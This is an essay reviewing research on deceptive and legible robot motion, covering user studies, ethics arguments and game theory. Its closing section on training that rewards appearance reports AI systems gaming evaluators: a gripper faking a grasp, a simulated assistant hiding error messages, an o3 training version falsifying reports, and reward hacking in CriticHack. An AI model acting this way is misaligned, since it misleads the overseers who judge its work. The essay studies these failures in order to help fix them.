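Dragan and colleagues' search makes only small changes to a straight path, so it can miss a much more deceptive path on the other side of an obstacle. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) removes this limitation for robots that move on a grid or road network. It uses linear programming, which can find the most deceptive of all possible routes, even when travel times are uncertain.

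In an online study with 320 people and a grid containing walls, paths from Savas and colleagues' method led to wrong guesses about the goal about twice as often as those from the earlier search, and ten times as often as the shortest route. In a second study, 240 people saw a scene with four possible goals. Their first guesses were not wrong significantly more often with the new method than with the earlier search. But people also gave a second guess, and the new method more often kept the actual goal out of both.

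They then planned a trip through Manhattan, using real data on traffic speeds and requiring at least an 80% chance of arriving on time. With 40 minutes available, the route headed for a decoy on the other side of the map before turning to the actual goal. With 30 minutes, it went directly to the goal.

The model includes a setting for how efficiently the observer expects the robot to move. If she expects it to wander at random, a detour gives her no reason to favour any goal, and the planner returns the shortest route. A robot can therefore mislead people with detours only if they assume it usually moves efficiently.

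### Stealing the robot's bottle

To learn how people feel about a robot that misleads them, Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game against one. The robot reached for one of two bottles, and the player had to work out which one and take it first. In two practice rounds, the robot moved predictably, once to each bottle. In the third round, it exaggerated its motion towards the bottle it was not going to take.

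Afterwards, players rated the robot as a better adversary (p < .001) and as less trustworthy (p < .01). They also rated it as more engaging (p = .032), but that result is no longer significant after correcting for the number of ratings tested. They rated it as more intelligent too, but that increase was not significant even without the correction. No comparison group played a third round with an honest robot, so some of the change may have come from playing another round.

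Only seven of the 12 thought the robot had misled them intentionally. Three thought the arm had to move that way, for instance because it needed to stretch out. The other two thought a programmer had designed the motion by hand. It wasn't designed by hand, although a person had decided to mislead them.

Most ratings changed more among players who thought the deception was intentional, though 12 people are too few to establish this. One of those players trusted the robot as much as before because it had broken no rules. Others agreed that it had played fairly but trusted it less after learning that it could trick them.

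### Repeated deception

If there are only two bottles and the robot always points to the wrong one, a player who notices can win by picking the other. Dragan and colleagues describe this as a game in which the robot either tells the truth with a legible path or lies with an exaggerated one. The player either trusts the path or assumes the opposite. She gains a point if she picks the actual goal and loses one otherwise, and the robot's score is the reverse of hers.

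| | Robot tells the truth | Robot lies |
|---|---|---|
| Player trusts the path | Player +1, robot −1 | Player −1, robot +1 |
| Player assumes the opposite | Player −1, robot +1 | Player +1, robot −1 |

If the robot lies with probability q, a player who always trusts it scores 1 − 2q per round on average, and one who always assumes the opposite scores 2q − 1. If the robot lies 80% of the time, assuming the opposite earns her 0.6 points a round. She gains nothing from either approach only when q is 0.5, so the robot's best strategy is to lie at random half the time, which makes its swings uninformative. With more than two goals, a robot that always lies is harder to beat, because ruling out the decoy still leaves at least two possible goals.

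Dragan and colleagues tested this with 51 people online. Each person watched a dot move in six rounds, guessed its goal halfway through each round and then saw where it went. In every round, one group saw the dot exaggerate its motion towards the decoy, while a second group saw it move ambiguously. A third group saw the mixed strategy, which began with a lie because nobody would expect one yet.

In the first round, the exaggerated path misled everyone who saw it, while the ambiguous path misled about 40%. By the sixth round, constant exaggeration had become much less effective and misled significantly fewer people than the ambiguous path (p < .01). Over all six rounds, these two strategies did not differ significantly. The mixed strategy produced significantly more wrong guesses than either.

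Part of that advantage came from using more misleading paths than truthful ones. The dot's path was misleading in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 and truthful in rounds 3 and 5, so anyone who always trusted it would have been wrong four times out of six. With three of each, they would have been wrong half the time, about as often as people were with the ambiguous paths.

People mostly kept trusting the dot, apparently because its motion sometimes showed its real goal. Dragan and colleagues expect that over many more rounds people would trust it only half the time, and the mixed strategy would then do no better than staying ambiguous.

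### Longer games

*Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (Ayub, Morales and Banerjee, 2021) extended the game to 20 rounds. While a simulated robot drove to one of two targets, 60 participants moved a slider towards the target they expected. The robot could exaggerate, switch, stay ambiguous or drive straight to its target, and the three deceptive strategies also had versions with an extra turn at the end. For half the participants, a program chose among the strategies at random. For the other half, an adaptive program made each strategy less likely after using it.

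With the adaptive program, the slider's average distance from the correct target stayed close to half the scale, the same as if people had left it in the middle. From the fifth round on, their error was significantly higher than with random choice. In theory, the adaptive program should be easier to exploit than random choice, because avoiding repeats gives an attentive observer a clue, but people apparently made little use of it. Ayub and colleagues think the repeats under random choice helped people more, because a strategy they had just seen no longer fooled them.

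The researchers also included the straight path as a way to mislead people. Someone who has learned that a robot heading left often ends up on the right may misread a straight drive to a goal on the left. Ayub and colleagues report that this happened, but they give no separate results for each strategy. If they are right, someone a robot has deceived will find it harder to infer its goal later, even from a path that would otherwise make it clear.

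Unlike the players in the bottle game, everyone who faced the adaptive program thought its movements were intentional. On 7-point scales, they gave it an average of 6.1 for entertainment and 2.2 for trust.

*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human observer with a neural network that learned from each of 400 rounds. The simulated robot crossed maps with obstacles and five possible goals. Fixed strategies, including one designed to stay ambiguous, misled the network at first but then lost their effect. The observer can learn to recognise even a path meant to be ambiguous if the planner keeps taking much the same roundabout route to a goal.

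Cao and colleagues' own planner changes its behaviour after every round. After every second round, it also adjusts the starting point for future changes to account for how the observer learns. Throughout the 400 rounds, the observer gave the actual goal a lower probability with this planner than with the other methods, though the planner's paths were slightly longer.

In another test, simulated pirates chased the robot by heading for whichever goal the network rated most likely. They caught it more often after more rounds of learning, whichever planner it used, but they caught it least often when it used the new planner. After each round, the new planner has the advantage of receiving the exact probability that the observer assigned to each goal, which would be hard to get from people.

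Exaggeration and ambiguity remain the standard strategies even when the decoy moves. In simulations in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), an exaggerating robot steers towards the decoy, while an ambiguous one follows the shifting line midway between the decoy and the actual goal. Both eventually turn towards the goal.

### A robot that teases people with ice cream

Researchers have done few experiments on how robot deception affects the people it misleads. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, Esposito, Rossi and Rossi's systematic review of research on human-robot interaction (HRI), found 16 that met its criteria. The effects ranged from lost trust to greater engagement.

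In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that misleads people for fun. Turkish ice cream sellers hold out a cone on a long rod, pull it away as the customer reaches for it, and eventually hand it over. The robot does the same with an arm, a 55-centimetre rod and a pretend cone held on by a magnet. A sensor tracks the person's hand, and the program predicts where the hand will be 0.15 seconds later.

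The robot performs five tricks in a fixed order. First, it bounces the cone from side to side in widening arcs. Then it twists the rod to flick the cone to the far side of the approaching hand. Next, it lets the hand get close before sweeping the cone away in a large arc. After that, it moves the cone around a circle, always opposite the hand, so people tend to chase it around when reaching straight across would work better. Finally, it waves the cone out of reach and then offers it properly.

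These tricks mislead the person only about where the cone will be a moment later. She knows that the robot is supposed to give it to her, and the tricks don't point to a decoy goal. Kim and colleagues designed them after watching videos of real sellers, and the program has no model of what she believes.

The analysis covered responses from 90 people, who each received the cone once with tricks and once without, in random order. Nobody had warned them about the tricks. For about a third of them, the tricks ran at the standard length, and for the others they lasted half or twice as long.

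People reported more pleasure, challenge and engagement with the tricks than with the plain handover, and rated the robot as slightly more competent. But they also rated it as less reliable, transparent, ethical and benevolent, and felt less safe and less competent themselves. The effect on perceived safety was about as large as the effect on pleasure (partial η² of .50 and .45). The length of the tricks did not significantly affect any of these ratings.

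The tricks may have affected what people would pay. Those who saw the longest tricks would have paid an average of $9.87 for an ice cream served that way and $4.59 for one served plainly (p = .01). The difference was not significant in the other two groups. These prices are very noisy, since the three groups valued the plain handover at $8.06, $4.51 and $4.59 even though the robot performed it in the same way for all of them.

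The experiment can't separate the effect of deception from the effect of a rod moving quickly near someone's hand. A better comparison would be an equally lively routine in which the cone doesn't dodge. People who grabbed the cone did not feel significantly safer than those who didn't, so failing to grab it doesn't seem to have caused the unease.

Kim and colleagues think such tricks could suit entertainment, hospitality and shops, but not settings such as healthcare or transport, where safety and reliability matter most. Each participant encountered the tricks only once, so the study can't show whether the fun would last or whether trust would fall further.

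### Clear to one observer and misleading to another

A volleyball player who feints wants to mislead her opponents without confusing her teammates. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) presents planners for this kind of problem, in which an agent must make its goals clear to cooperative observers while hiding them from adversaries. To do this, the agent needs to know what each observer can sense and already knows.

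Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, apply the idea to continuous motion. Their planner, DUBIOUS, gives each observer a motive M between −1 (hostile) and +1 (friendly), and a region that she can see. The aim is to maximize

Σ M × legibility, over friendly observers + Σ |M| × (1 − legibility), over hostile observers

Legibility here is Dragan's score, calculated from the part of the path that the observer can see.

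The planner can either reward the robot for pointing hostile observers to a decoy or penalise it for entering their view. A small change to the path can suddenly bring the robot into or out of sight, so the gradient search no longer works. The planner instead tries 100 random variations of the path at a time and uses their scores to improve it.

The tests used simulated observers who reason exactly as the formula assumes. In one test, a single friendly observer could see only part of the area. The path that would have been clearest to someone who could see everything passed outside her view and scored 0.333 for legibility. A straight path scored 0.440, and the planner's path, which stayed in her view longer, scored 0.452.

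The table shows the results for one friendly and one hostile observer. A good path scores high for the friendly observer and low for the hostile one.

| Scene | Path | Legibility to the friendly observer | Legibility to the hostile observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly overlapping views, motives +1 and −1 | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Avoidance | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friendly view inside the hostile one, motives +1 and −0.25 | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
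| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Hostile view inside the friendly one, motives +0.25 and −1 | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

The planner did well when the observers' views overlapped only partly, because the robot could reveal its goal where only the friendly observer was watching. However, the scoring rule exaggerates the benefit of staying out of the hostile observer's view. It gives an unseen path a score of zero, even though an observer who sees nothing can still guess the goal.

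In the second scene, the planner weighted the friendly observer four times as heavily as the hostile one, yet its path was less clear to the friendly observer than a straight line. The straight path also scores higher on the planner's stated objective, at 0.57 compared with 0.54 for the planned path. This may be because the search uses a different cost function, which rewards pointing to the decoy. Yammanuru and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the two motives reduced clarity for friendly observers.

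In both scenes where one observer's view lay inside the other's, the path became less clear to both observers by nearly the same amount. This is hard to avoid, because two people who see the same movements, start with the same beliefs and reason the same way will reach the same conclusion. To inform just one of them, the robot has to use something that only that person can see or already knows.

Yammanuru and colleagues mention factories and assistance to people as settings where a robot should make its intentions clear, and military operations and games as settings where it may need to hide them. They also suggest that warehouse robots, autonomous vehicles and patrol robots often work among other decision-makers, some of whom they may not trust. The current planner is far from ready for such uses because it assumes that there are no obstacles, that the observers stand still and that the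 robot knows every observer's view and motive.

### Deceiving by accident

A robot can also mislead people by accident, as when one person in the café felt tricked by functional motion. Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot that can measure how deceptive a path is can also avoid this. Before it moves, it can calculate how probable its real goal will seem at each point on the way. If a functional planner sent the hand through (−2, 3) on its way to the right-hand bottle, the robot could detect that this motion would suggest the wrong bottle for most of the reach, and look for another path.

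This wouldn't require much new software, since a robot could use the legibility score from the café study to reject misleading paths. If several people were watching, it would need to repeat the check from each person's position.

The check is reliable only if the observer model is accurate. People had such different ideas about how HERB's arm worked that a path could pass the check and still mislead some of them. The robot might also mislead an observer unintentionally by detouring around a box she can't see, because she would probably think it was heading somewhere else.

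## Telling helpful signalling from misleading exaggeration

A planner can use the same search to bend a robot's path towards the bottle it will take or towards a decoy goal. In both cases, it predicts what the observer will infer and chooses a motion for its effect on her belief. This can't be what makes a motion deceptive, because legible motion is chosen the same way.

Intention doesn't settle the matter either, because philosophers disagree about whether deception requires it. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, give definitions from both sides. Carson defines deceiving someone, roughly, as intentionally causing her to have false beliefs. Bok requires intention for lying but not for deception, since a person who repeats a mistake in good faith can still deceive a listener. Sharkey and Sharkey agree with Bok, and one of their examples is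 the viceroy butterfly, which birds avoid because it looks like the inedible monarch. In the café, one person felt tricked by functional motion. If the arm's motion led that person to expect the wrong cup, it was deceptive by Bok's definition but not by Carson's.

### Five tests

A designer can get around this dispute by asking what a motion does to the observer, whatever anyone intended. Five questions cover most of what the rival accounts care about:

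1. Is the belief that the motion produces true?
2. Does the observer have good reason to be as confident as she is?
3. Does the motion also produce false side beliefs, for instance about the robot's skill?
4. Would the signal still work if someone told her its purpose?
5. Whose interests does it serve?

A robot's motion can mislead people even when what they infer is true, because they can believe it too firmly or for bad reasons. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* describes Isaac and Bridewell's account of deception, which includes "bullshitting", or reckless disregard for the truth. A robot does something similar if it always moves as if it were certain. An observer may correctly infer where it is going, but she would have been just as sure if it had been guessing.

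Side beliefs are the other things an observer concludes from the signal. A decisive swing may correctly show which cup a robot arm will take and also suggest that the arm can see the observer's hand. Some people who sorted blocks beside a Baxter robot wrongly believed it sensed where they were. Sharkey and Sharkey list overestimating a robot's abilities among the main risks of deception, because people may then leave it to make decisions it can't make well.

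By Bayes' rule, disclosure can strengthen a helpful signal. In the two-cup example, a wide swing to the left made the observer 91% sure that the robot was reaching for the left cup. If someone tells her that the robot swings on purpose to show where it is going, she might expect the swing in 90 of 100 reaches for the left cup instead of 10, and still in only 1 of 100 for the right one. Seeing the swing would then make her 99% sure. But a decoy swing stops working once she knows that the robot always points to the wrong cup.

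Some signals keep working after disclosure only because people can't help reacting to them. Sharkey and Sharkey discuss a proposal for a law requiring robots to continually remind users that they are machines without emotions, but doubt that this would stop people from becoming attached. So the disclosure test must check whether an informed observer would still have good grounds for her belief, not only whether she would still react.

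Danaher uses the play *Cyrano de Bergerac* to ask whose interests a signal serves. In the play, Cyrano writes love letters for a more handsome man, and Roxane falls for the man she thinks wrote them. A company with its own motives may similarly be behind a robot's signals. Suppose a delivery firm has its robots signal early and firmly which side they will pass on, so that people get out of the way. Everything people infer is true, they have good reason to be confident, and the firm could print its policy on the robot without weakening the effect. If the policy is objectionable, it is because it pressures people to move, which is an objection to manipulation more than to deception.

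### The cases side by side

The table applies the tests to cases from the earlier experiments. Most entries are judgements, because the researchers rarely measured side beliefs and almost never tested the effect of disclosure.

| Motion or signal | True belief? | Confidence warranted? | False side beliefs? | Works if disclosed? | Whose interests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café arm swings to show its cup | Yes | Yes, the cup was already fixed | Slight: some recalled a direct path | Yes | Both |
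| Hallway robot signals a fixed side | Yes | Yes | None known | Yes | Both, but she has no say in the side |
| Hallway robot adapts its side | Yes, if it keeps to that side | Only once it stops adapting | Perhaps that it yielded to her wishes | Yes | Both |
| Van's light pulses before it brakes | Yes, in the trials | Only if the van always stops | Perhaps that other lanes are safe | Yes, people had learned its meaning | Both |
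| Stuck arm mimes lifting a cup | Yes | Yes | That it is still trying | Probably | Both |
| Assistive arm exaggerates its guess | Yes, about the guess | Not about how sure the robot is | Perhaps that it is more capable than it is | Yes | The user's, if the guess is right |
| Arm reaches towards a decoy | No | No | Some thought it needed to stretch | No | One player's against the other's |
| Ice cream robot dodges a hand | No, for a moment | No | None known | Probably | Both, though people felt less safe |

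The decoy reach does worst, but players in the bottle game accepted it as fair because it broke no rules. The ice cream robot also misleads people, but a warning might not spoil the effect. Kim and colleagues call the street routine recognisably performative and note that it always ends with the customer getting the cone. In *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2018) compares technological illusions to stage magic. As Sharkey and Sharkey describe his view, the audience helps to create the performance and may know that it is a trick.

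If people were warned about the ice cream robot's tricks, the tricks might not count as deception. The psychologist Aldert Vrij, quoted by Tech4Future, says that deception must be "intentional and without prior warning", and nobody had warned the people who met the robot. A sign beside it saying that it plays tricks would be easy to test, and might reduce the unease without losing much of the fun.

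The assistive arm is a harder case because it does nearly everything right. It shows the user which object it has inferred, but not how certain that inference is. The planner's objective causes this fault.

### When the robot's intent is unsettled

Dragan's legibility score assumes that the robot's goal is fixed before it moves. The following example uses invented numbers to show what can happen when the goal isn't fixed.

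A robot and a woman are approaching each other in a hallway. There is a 70% chance that the robot will pass on her right and a 30% chance that it will have to go to her left, perhaps because someone often opens a door on the right. Its planner makes it swing to her right anyway, which raises her belief that it will pass on that side from 50% to 95%. She steps left as soon as she is 90% sure, which means she accepts being wrong at most 10 times in 100. But in 30 out of 100 such encounters, the robot then goes left too and blocks her way.

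Her 90% standard also implies how bad she thinks a wrong step is. If a correct step gains her 1 unit compared with waiting, a wrong one must lose her 9, because the two balance when she is 90% sure (0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9). When she is 95% sure, she expects to gain 0.5 units by stepping (0.95 − 0.45). But the real chance that the step is correct is 70%, so she loses 2 units on average (0.7 − 2.7). If the robot's motion had left her 70% sure, she would have waited and done better.

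The robot has a 70% chance of passing on the right, so making her more confident that it will helps only until she is 70% sure, and after that it misleads her. If the robot had been certain to pass on the right, every increase in her confidence would have made her belief more accurate.

It might seem enough to average the legibility score over the things the robot might do. If q is her belief that the robot will pass on the right, the average is

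0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which keeps rising until q is 1. A planner that maximizes this average would still try to make her certain. What it needs is a score that punishes misplaced confidence more heavily, such as the logarithmic score

0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This is highest when q is 0.7, where it equals −0.61. It falls to −0.69 if she has no idea which side to expect (q = 0.5) and to −0.93 if she is 95% sure (q = 0.95), so by this measure the exaggerated swing leaves her worse informed than no signal at all. When the robot's intent is settled, the second term disappears and the best value of q is 1, so ordinary legible motion is the special case in which the robot's own probability is 100%.

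To be calibrated, the robot should aim to make the observer's belief match its actual chance of doing each thing. In the two-bottle formula with an even prior, her belief reaches 70% when the extra length of the trip to the wrong goal exceeds that of the trip to the right goal by ln(7/3), or about 0.85 units, and 95% when the difference is ln 19, or about 2.94 units. The swing to (2, 3) had a difference of 1.06 units and a probability of 74%, so a slightly smaller swing would bring her belief to 70%. The robot could widen the swing once its side was settled.

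Giving an observer a chosen level of confidence takes a better observer model than legible motion does. Making the observer as sure as possible only requires working out which way to swing the arm, while making them 70% sure also requires working out how far. That distance is hard to set because people had such different ideas about HERB's arm that the same swing could easily leave one person 60% sure and another 85%. The robot's estimate of how likely it is to do what the observer expects must also be accurate. Designers could check both by pausing many encounters partway, asking people how sure they are, and comparing their answers with how often the robot then did what they expected.

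In a hallway, a simpler remedy is for the robot to commit to the side it has signalled. If it then goes left only in an emergency, a person's 95% confidence that it will go right becomes roughly accurate. The robot will sometimes have to wait for a door to close, but a person who is only 70% sure also has to wait, and if both wait, they may then keep moving into each other's way. So I expect early commitment to work better in most hallways, and calibrated motion to matter more where the robot can't commit, such as when an assistive arm hasn't yet identified which object its user wants.

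### What expressive movement leads people to expect

A robot's manner can also mislead people about its abilities. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues studied how people react when an expressive robot starts making mistakes (*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, *Science Robotics*, July 2026). According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper made eye contact, nodded and gestured with half of the men, while with the rest it said the same things without moving.

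Each man had three sessions with the robot Pepper. In one task, he chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper then argued for a different one. In another, he ranked five paintings and could revise the ranking after hearing Pepper's critique. In the first two sessions, Pepper's arguments made sense. In the third, Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices illogically.

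Once the mistakes began, Pepper's influence on people's choices fell by more than half, and trust fell sharply for both versions. Accounts differ on how much the expressive movement mattered. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Drexel University reports only that the loss of trust carried over into people's decisions when the robot was expressive. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' own popular account, is the most cautious. It reports that mistakes reduced trust and influence with either version, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the mistakes.

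The expressive robot's mistakes came with more activity in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds. The men with more oxytocin, a hormone better known for its role in bonding, trusted the robot less and followed its advice less often. Topoglu and colleagues interpret this as vigilance towards a partner who has broken a social rule. The analysis linking brain activity to oxytocin, trust and influence was exploratory. The mistakes came last in the main experiment, so tiredness may have contributed. Further analyses that included a balanced order gave slight support for the same pattern.

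These results fit the idea that nodding and eye contact also lead people to believe the robot understands conversation about as well as a person does. De Visser says that expressiveness raises expectations that the robot then fails to meet. But trust, hormones and brain activity are indirect evidence of what people thought Pepper could do. Asking them about its abilities before its first mistake would have tested the idea better. The study also compared a set of social cues with none, so it doesn't show that a legible arm movement would raise expectations in the same way. De Visser's advice that trust should be "calibrated rather than simply maximized" applies to both social cues and legible motion.

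### Whether robots may deceive

Roboticists who defend some deception start with cases where honesty would be foolish. In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin imagine a valuable robot on a military base that attackers are about to overrun. It can hide in one of three corridors. If it hides in the left one and leaves muddy tracks to the centre one, a soldier who follows the tracks won't find it. They define deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, and argue that it works only if the robot has a good model of the individual it is deceiving. Legible motion depends on the same kind of model.

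They decide whether a situation warrants deception mainly by how much each side's outcome depends on what the other does and whether the two sides' interests conflict. When a soldier is hunting a robot, each one's outcome depends heavily on what the other does, and their interests conflict. In the café, the robot and the person also depend on each other but want the same thing, so this reasoning gives the robot no grounds for misleading her. The reasoning also considers only advantage, which is not enough to justify deception morally.

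Danaher sets out the moral case for allowing robots to deceive people in some situations. Most people would admire someone who lied to the Nazi authorities to protect Jews hiding in the basement, but a robot that could never mislead anyone would have to give them away. Everyday life also needs milder deceptions, since people get along partly by flattering each other and hiding what they think. Danaher lists Wagner and Arkin, and Shim and Arkin, among the roboticists who think some deception is tolerable and perhaps necessary. Isaac and Bridewell accept robot deception whenever it serves a greater good. Danaher also cites studies suggesting that results matter more when people judge robots than when they judge other people, so people may expect a robot to lie if the result is good enough.

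This is a strong argument against a complete ban. It is a weaker defence of the physiotherapy robot that tricks patients into using more force, because the therapist could ask their permission beforehand. A patient could agree to some misleading feedback without knowing when it would come, as players in a game agree to bluffing. *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018) raises the question of whether people would accept a robot that misled them for their own good, and describes the possibility as attracting far less concern than other dangers of AI and robotics.

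Sharkey and Sharkey think that good intentions don't excuse harmful deception. They judge deception by its likely effects on individuals and society, and they hold developers responsible for harm they should have foreseen. The worst dangers they describe involve people who can't easily recognise a robot's deception. A child may come to prefer the robot's company, or a relative may visit less often an old person who seems to have a companion. Sharkey and Sharkey propose requiring manufacturers of robots for such sensitive uses to show that the robots do no psychological harm, as drug companies have to provide evidence about their products.

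They don't condemn every illusion and accept that robot pets can improve the well-being of vulnerable people. Both camps therefore judge illusions by their consequences and differ mainly over who bears the burden of proof. Others object on principle. Sparrow, whom Sharkey and Sharkey cite, thinks imaginary relationships with robots violate a duty to see the world as it is, and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers robots problematic if deception in how they look or work threatens human dignity or respect for humanity.

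Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception: false signals about the outside world, signals that suggest an ability or inner state the robot lacks, and signals that conceal one it has. He worries most about concealment, which he calls betrayal. His example is a robot that turns its eyes away from you while a hidden camera keeps recording. A decoy reach conceals the robot's actual goal, so it seems to belong in this category, though the players had agreed to a contest.

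He is much less worried about signals of abilities or feelings that a robot supposedly lacks. Behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of what goes on inside someone else, so he thinks a robot that consistently behaves as if it cares gives people good reason to treat the caring as genuine. Such a signal is deceptive only if the rest of the robot's behaviour contradicts it. By this standard, an arm's confident movement would be deceptive if the arm kept dropping cups.

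*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) applies his categories to a small humanoid robot used with autistic children. It agrees that concealment is the most likely to cause harm, but argues that a robot's apparent feelings may be worse for children than for adults, because over many meetings a child may come to believe in a friendship that the robot can't form.

Another difficulty arises when designers optimise the behaviour that people rely on as evidence. Danaher advises anyone in doubt to look at more of what the robot does. That works if some of the evidence is outside the designer's control, but a planner given the observer's position can make everything she sees consistent. Training can have the same effect even if nobody intends it.

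### Training that rewards appearance

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgements. An evaluator repeatedly watched two short clips and picked the better one. A program used these choices to build a model of what the evaluator wanted, and the robot learned by trial and error to score well on that model. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that one robot meant to grasp objects instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

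This robot's behaviour became misleading because the evaluator approved of what looked like a grasp, even though nobody had programmed the robot with a model of the observer. The behaviour fails the tests much as a decoy reach does, because the evaluator's belief was false and an evaluator who knew about the trick would have stopped rewarding it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out when this kind of training goes wrong. Dragan is one of the authors. For everything a trained system might do, they compare its true value to the evaluator, G, with the value she would assign from what she can see, G_obs. She may be wrong in either direction:

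overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

A system shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with some reference behaviour, if it makes the observer overestimate its performance more on average and looks better to her as a result. It shows *overjustification* if it makes her underestimate its performance less on average but does a worse job in order to look good. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

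They prove that if training finds the behaviour that looks best, and this isn't the behaviour that is best, at least one of the two must occur. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator, and that the truly best behaviour isn't tied for looking best. The reasoning is short. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The trained behaviour appears better than the best behaviour but is actually worse, so its overestimation must be higher or its underestimation lower. Higher overestimation in a behaviour that appears better is called deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation in a behaviour that is actually worse is called overjustification.

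These invented values show how the definitions apply to a reaching arm:

| Motion | True value | Apparent value | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reach | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Exaggerated reach | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gripper held in front of the object | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Compared with the direct reach, the false grasp is deceptive inflation. It also technically counts as overjustification, since the evaluator no longer underestimates the robot. The exaggerated reach is overjustification but not deceptive inflation, because it gives her an accurate impression, though the robot does slightly worse work to create it.

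That description also seems to fit legible motion, which gives up some efficiency to make the robot easier to understand. The difference is whether anyone can use that understanding. Suppose the evaluator is also a café worker who can start her own task earlier because of the swing, and this is worth 2 units to her. The exaggerated reach then has a true value of 11 and is the better motion. But when people supervised an arm placing coloured shapes, legible motion didn't make them correct it any earlier, because they waited until the last moment anyway. An exaggeration that takes extra time in a task like that comes close to overjustification.

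Lang and colleagues also checked their theory in small simulations of a software assistant. In one, the assistant could hide the error messages from a failed installation, and it learned to do so if the simulated evaluator wasn't suspicious enough of a missing message. In another, a successful installation left nothing in the log. If the evaluator was too suspicious of an empty log, the assistant learned to produce long logs she didn't want to read. The evaluator therefore needs to be about as suspicious as the facts warrant.

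Disclosure would solve the problem in an ideal case. Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly, the true and apparent values would be equal on average. They call this unrealistic. A partial remedy is to account for what the evaluator can't see when training the system. This produced the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, though the researchers attribute one of the three to luck.

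Lang and Forré (2025) develop that remedy in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* and return to the gripper. If the program's model of the evaluator includes her belief that the robot grasped the ball, the program can treat her approval as approval of grasping, not of what the gripper did. Like legible motion, this approach requires an observer model, but it uses the model to interpret her feedback rather than to steer her beliefs. The work is theoretical so far. *RLHS* (2025) instead emphasises what happens to people after they have acted on what a system told them. For the gripper, that would mean asking the evaluator again once the robot had tried to lift the object.

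Much of the evidence since 2024 comes from language models. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which models trained on human feedback persuaded evaluators with little time that the models' answers were better than they were. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late version of a model from the training of OpenAI's o3. The researchers gave each version different beliefs about whether its grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. These beliefs had little effect on how often the early version broke promises or falsified reports, but they affected the late version much more. When the late version believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise in only 9% of cases.

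The same problem arises when other programs judge robots from camera images. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a Google model that gave a robot full marks for placing a toy monkey on a towel, although the last image showed the monkey still in the air above the towel. Human evaluators made a similar mistake with the gripper in 2017.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured what such mistakes do to training. A simulated robot had to open the middle one of several drawers, and a program called Robometer scored its attempts from images. Training on these scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. When the researchers instead rewarded the robot for actually opening the right drawer, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. On a real arm, wrong-drawer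 failures occurred in 8% of trials before training, 24% after training with Robometer, and 10% after training on actual success.

The usual checks would have missed this, because Robometer scored the success higher in about 85% of comparisons between a success and a failure. But most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the attempts it replaces, so both successes and confident openings of the wrong drawer replaced feeble attempts. If Robometer is the observer, this looks like deceptive inflation, because the robots trained on its scores received higher scores than those trained on actual success while making more of the mistakes that it overrated.

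Luo and colleagues used this explanation to predict which of three arrangements of cubes would cause trouble in a stacking task. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't raise it in the other two. To fix the problem, they redrew the images before scoring each attempt, putting every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, so that opening the wrong drawer looked like doing nothing. Wrong-drawer failures on the real arm then fell to 11%, and the success rate stayed about the same. Like OpenAI's white lines, this fix changes what the evaluator sees without changing the robot's training method.
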